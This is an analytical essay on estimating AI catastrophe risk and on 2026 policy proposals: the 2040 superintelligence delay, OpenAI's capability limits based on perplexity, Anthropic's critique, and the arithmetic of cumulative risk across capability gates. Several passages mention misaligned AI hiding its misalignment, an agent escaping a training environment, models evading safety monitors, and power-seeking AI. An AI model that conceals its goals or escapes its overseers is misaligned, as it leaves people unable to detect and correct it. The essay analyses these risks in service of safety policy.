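Years without a catastrophe do little to settle even large disagreements about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on it. The concerned group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Suppose we initially consider the two groups equally likely to be right, and spread each forecast evenly over the period. After half the period without a catastrophe, the probability that the concerned group is right would fall only from 50% to 47%. If humanity reached 2100 without one, it would still be 44%.

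Long exposure to the same danger is more informative. If the existential hazard from nuclear arsenals had been 4% a year since 1949, humanity would have had only about a 5% chance of lasting until now. That is a good reason to doubt so high a rate. (Nobody would be alive to record the opposite result, and philosophers disagree about how much this weakens such evidence.)

Early AI systems may not pose the same danger as later ones. Suppose there is an even chance that advanced AI will tend to seek power. If it does, early systems have a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, because they are usually too weak to succeed, and superintelligent systems have a 90% chance. The risk from superintelligence is then about 45% both before the early stage and after surviving it, because survival was almost certain whether or not AI seeks power. If early power-seeking systems instead had a 50%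 chance of causing a catastrophe, surviving them would lower the later risk to 30%.

Whether smaller incidents occur could be better evidence than survival. Some researchers expect that if alignment fails, AI systems will cause visible harm well before they can kill everyone. If power-seeking systems had an 80% chance of causing a serious but contained incident, and harmless ones a 10% chance, an early stage without such an incident would cut the later risk from 45% to about 16%.

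In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, happens by 2031. Together these imply about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031, which suggests that a few years without one would not be surprising.

An early stage without incidents is also less reassuring if misaligned systems hide their misalignment, as Kokotajlo warns they can. Power-seeking systems would then cause early incidents about as rarely as harmless ones, so the absence of incidents would leave the later risk at about 45%.

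## Capability limits and calendar delays proposed in 2026

People who want to limit the risk from AI have to choose rules without knowing the hazard rate, because neither humanity's survival so far nor a lack of incidents shows how dangerous the next stage of AI will be. Two kinds of rule attracted attention in 2026. In July, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. In November, the leaders of OpenAI proposed capability limits that developers could pass only after showing they had adequate safeguards.

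### Delaying superintelligence until 2040

The AI Futures Project set out its proposal in a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the scenario is a wish list, unlike the group's earlier *AI 2027*, which was a prediction. According to Axios' *First look*, the plan calls for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown" as part of a deal among all the major powers. Companies in several countries would then work towards superintelligence slowly instead of racing one another in secret. Kokotajlo wants them to reveal "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders can check their work. Larsen, a co-author, hopes to stretch development that might otherwise take a single year over perhaps a decade.

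AI would keep improving during much of what Semafor calls a temporary pause in frontier research. In the plan's scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. The world would therefore spend years with AI far more capable than today's, and the risk from any state hazard at those capability levels would accumulate for longer.

The benefit of a delay depends on the safety work that people do in the meantime. Suppose that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030 and that the passage to it has a cumulative hazard of 0.50, a 39% risk. A ten-year delay with a state hazard of 0.5% a year adds 0.05 to the cumulative hazard. Without useful safety work during the delay, the total risk rises to 42%. If safety work halves the hazard of the passage every five years, the total risk falls to 16%.

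A date alone doesn't limit what developers do afterwards. If they rushed ahead in 2040 and doubled the hazard of the passage, the total in the second case would be 26% instead of 16%. That is still better than no delay, but the rush would undo much of the benefit. The date is also fixed regardless of how the research goes, so it may turn out to be years too early or needlessly late.

### OpenAI's evolving limits

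Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published their proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but want "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also want developers to have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. Downes (2026) quotes both principles in a short commentary with the same title.

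The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the reason for having limits even if alignment succeeds: a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what AI models do. They don't specify where the threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment, and they say this put the company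 at a real competitive disadvantage.

An important advantage of capability limits over dates is that they don't depend on a forecast of how fast AI will progress. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, points out that people with very different expectations can support rules that take effect only when AI reaches certain thresholds. Such a limit imposes little burden if progress stalls and takes effect sooner if progress speeds up. Even professional forecasters keep changing their dates, so relying on the year 2040 alone seems unwise.

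### Converting between years and doublings

METR measures AI progress by the "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. METR's figure in March 2025 was roughly seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about an update between the two, had already estimated growth of about tenfold a year and expected a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The November figure still corresponds to about tenfold a year. (METR has changed its set of tasks since March 2025, so part of the difference may come from the measurement.)

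The table compares the two paces under two assumptions about hazard. The last two rows cover a rise in time horizon from 27 hours, the highest METR reported for public models in November, to 2,000 hours, about a working year. That is 6.2 doublings, which take 3.6 years at the older pace and 1.9 years at the newer one.

| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings per year | 1.7 | 3.3 |
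| Yearly growth in time horizon | 3.3-fold | 10-fold |
| Yearly hazard, if each doubling carries 1% | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| Hazard per doubling, if each year carries 1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| H from 27 to 2,000 hours, at 1% per doubling | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| H from 27 to 2,000 hours, at 1% a year | 0.036 | 0.019 |

If the hazard is 1% per doubling (a speed exponent z of 1), the yearly hazard has nearly doubled since METR's earlier estimate, but the hazard at each level of AI and the total for the passage are unchanged. If the hazard is 1% a year (z = 0), the faster pace has halved the total. If z is above 1, the faster pace raises the total.

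The choice of unit also affects how strict a rule is. To keep the risk at 1% a year, a regulator would have had to halve the permitted risk per doubling as progress sped up. A one-year delay now holds back about twice as many doublings as it would have at the earlier pace.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

A capability limit needs a measure, and Altman and Brockman favour the one that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed eight days earlier. A language model predicts a text piece by piece, and each piece, called a token, is a word or part of one. If the model gives probability p_i to the token that actually comes next, its average loss over N tokens is

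L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p_i

and its perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 10 means that the model predicts as well as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens each time. Lower scores are better. Developers calculate the score after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. A second stage, reinforcement learning, then teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant by rewarding good results.

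Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most other techniques in AI only make use of the intelligence that comes from learning to predict. He proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. He published OpenAI's scores to start the process.

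*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the measure has stayed useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete, and that improvements in it have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. The measure also reflects better algorithms, which a limit on computing power would miss. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A limit of 10^26 operations would not have stopped those models.

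But OpenAI's own history suggests that a perplexity limit could miss even more. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. In those years OpenAI made most of its progress after pretraining, including the move to models that reason at length before answering. If developers had agreed in 2023 to go no further than slightly beyond GPT-4's score, the limit might have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed nearly everything else. (A change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may explain some of the flatness, and Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement.)

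A perplexity score also does not show what a model can do. The same post quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. A regulator could therefore measure perplexity precisely and still not know where to set the limit.

### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied to Pachocki and published the company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and wants to work with others on shared measures, but gives three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

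He first objects that loss does not capture capability gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. If Anthropic's version uses the same scale as the public index, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is about a year and a half of progress at the rate the AI Futures Project estimated in mid-2026.

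Loss puts GPT-4.5 and o3 in the wrong order, which is a more serious problem than the arbitrary scale of capability indices. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for heat. A limit can work without such units, because it only has to separate models above some level from models below it, but the measure it uses must put models in the right order.

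Kaplan also objects that companies could game the measure. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, makes the same point with the example of a very capable model trained never to use the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but it may be unclear whether a new training objective or an unusual way of splitting text into tokens counts as cheating.

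Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Suppose, for illustration, that each index point carries a hazard of 0.1% if it comes from pretraining and 0.2% if it comes from reinforcement learning. Gaining 10 points from each gives H = 0.03, while gaining all 20 from reinforcement learning gives H = 0.04. In this example, the limit would increase the hazard of the same advance by a third, unless the slower pace gave people time to make it safer.

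Larsen and colleagues accept most of these criticisms and still support a perplexity limit, though they prefer other ways of slowing AI. They also warn of an overhang, because companies could keep discovering better algorithms that they were not yet allowed to use. If the limit ended, or someone leaked or stole the algorithms, capability could jump. But they note that developers may never use up the overhang if the limit is lifted gradually. They would like to restrict algorithmic progress as well.

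Their more troubling point is that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then help build still smarter AI without breaking the limit, so auditors would find no violation. A perplexity limit therefore seems useful mainly as part of a wider agreement, as Larsen and colleagues also think.

Kaplan instead proposes tracking loss together with a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade safety monitors and the degree to which AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors working inside the companies would check the results. These measurements would follow the danger more closely than loss alone, but they are harder to make.

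### Why capability is getting harder to measure

Enforcing a capability limit requires showing that a model is below it. An ordinary test can show that a model has an ability, but a model may fail only because the testers didn't find the right way to draw the ability out. Once a model passes nearly everything on a test, the test no longer gives an upper bound on its capability.

METR rates a task by how long it takes people, so harder tasks need longer and more expensive human trials. METR's November update included some tasks whose difficulty had only been estimated, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Rapid AI progress makes the problem worse, because designers who need a year to build a set of tests have to aim at models with about ten times the time horizon of today's.

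AI has improved quickly on coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but remains weaker at tasks that require judgment. In one test, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It isn't clear how far gains on checkable tasks carry over to work such as choosing a research direction, which matters a great deal for whether AI can improve itself. A limit based only on checkable tasks might therefore take effect too early, while one that relied on human judgment would be slower to apply and easier to dispute.

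Outsiders may also be unable to publish the evidence they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Even if the hazard per unit of capability were known exactly, that range would leave the yearly hazard uncertain by a factor of more than two.

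The 2040 plan also has this problem, because somebody has to decide which systems count as superintelligence and must wait. But it needs only one such boundary, while OpenAI's proposal needs a series of them.

### Many small risks

Altman and Brockman don't say how much risk may remain once a developer has sufficient safeguards. Suppose that each threshold is a gate, and that developers may pass it only if the chance of an existential catastrophe from doing so is at most 1%. If they pass N gates at that limit, the cumulative risk is

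1 − 0.99^N

The total risk is 9.6% after ten gates and 18.2% after twenty. If the gates never ended, it would approach certainty even if every developer obeyed the rule at each one. Downes calls OpenAI's proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Any single threshold could delay AI for years, but Downes is right that the proposal doesn't limit the total risk.

The number of gates is also partly arbitrary. If a regulator divides the same range of capability into twenty gates instead of ten and keeps the 1% limit for each, the rule permits nearly twice the total risk. The total risk also grows with the number of companies. If five companies each pass ten gates, and each passage carries an independent 1% risk, the total is 39%.

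The total risk is bounded if the number of gates is fixed, which means choosing a final capability level that AI may not exceed. It is also bounded if the permitted risk shrinks fast enough from each gate to the next.

| Permitted risk at each gate | Total after 10 gates | After 20 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 9.6% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
| 1%, then 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on | 2.9% | 3.5% | 5.1% |
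| 1%, then half the previous limit each time | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Under the second rule, the total permitted risk still approaches certainty as gates are added, for the same reason that a hazard falling as 1/t doesn't allow indefinite survival. The third rule never permits a total risk above 2%, however many gates there are, but it soon becomes extremely strict. It would allow a risk of only about 1 in 50,000 at the tenth gate, and no present method of evaluating AI could establish a risk that low.

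A shared risk budget is more flexible. If everyone together may take a total risk of 5%, the budget is H = 0.051, and every passage by any company uses some of it. Five passages at 1% would nearly exhaust it. Companies would have a reason not to use the budget on minor advances, and they would gain nothing by splitting a gate in two. But an organization would have to estimate the risks, divide the budget among rivals and stop all further advances when it ran out. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has proposed such an organization.

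Errors in the estimates add up as well. Suppose an evaluator puts the risk at each gate at 1%, but has a 5% chance of missing a flaw that makes it 20%. The average risk per gate is then nearly 2%, and if the errors are independent, the total risk over ten gates is about 18% instead of 9.6%.

### Time spent between gates

The sums so far count only the risk of passing each gate. A capability limit doesn't restrict how long the world stays at the level below it, and developers who can't show adequate safeguards might wait there for decades. If AI at each level has a state hazard of 0.5% a year, a one-year wait before each of ten gates raises the total risk from 9.6% to 14%, and a five-year wait raises it to 30%. A risk budget would have to include this hazard, because long waits between very cautious gates could push the total over the budget. If safety improves with calendar time, the state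 hazard may fall during the wait, and the later gates may become safer to pass.

A proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei attaches a calendar delay to each capability step. After training a model that advances the frontier, a company would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. The wait would slow progress only to the extent that the new model is more useful than the old one. With a two-month wait, the company would lose about half a month of progress if the new model would make research 30% faster, and about 1.3 months if it would make research three times as fast. The rule would therefore slow progress most when AI contributes most to its own improvement, which is also when people most need time to examine each model. But the wait would end on schedule whatever they find, so the rule limits the speed of progress and not the risk at each step.

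Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks in late November, citing concerns about AI improving itself. Six weeks is about two fifths of a doubling at METR's latest pace.
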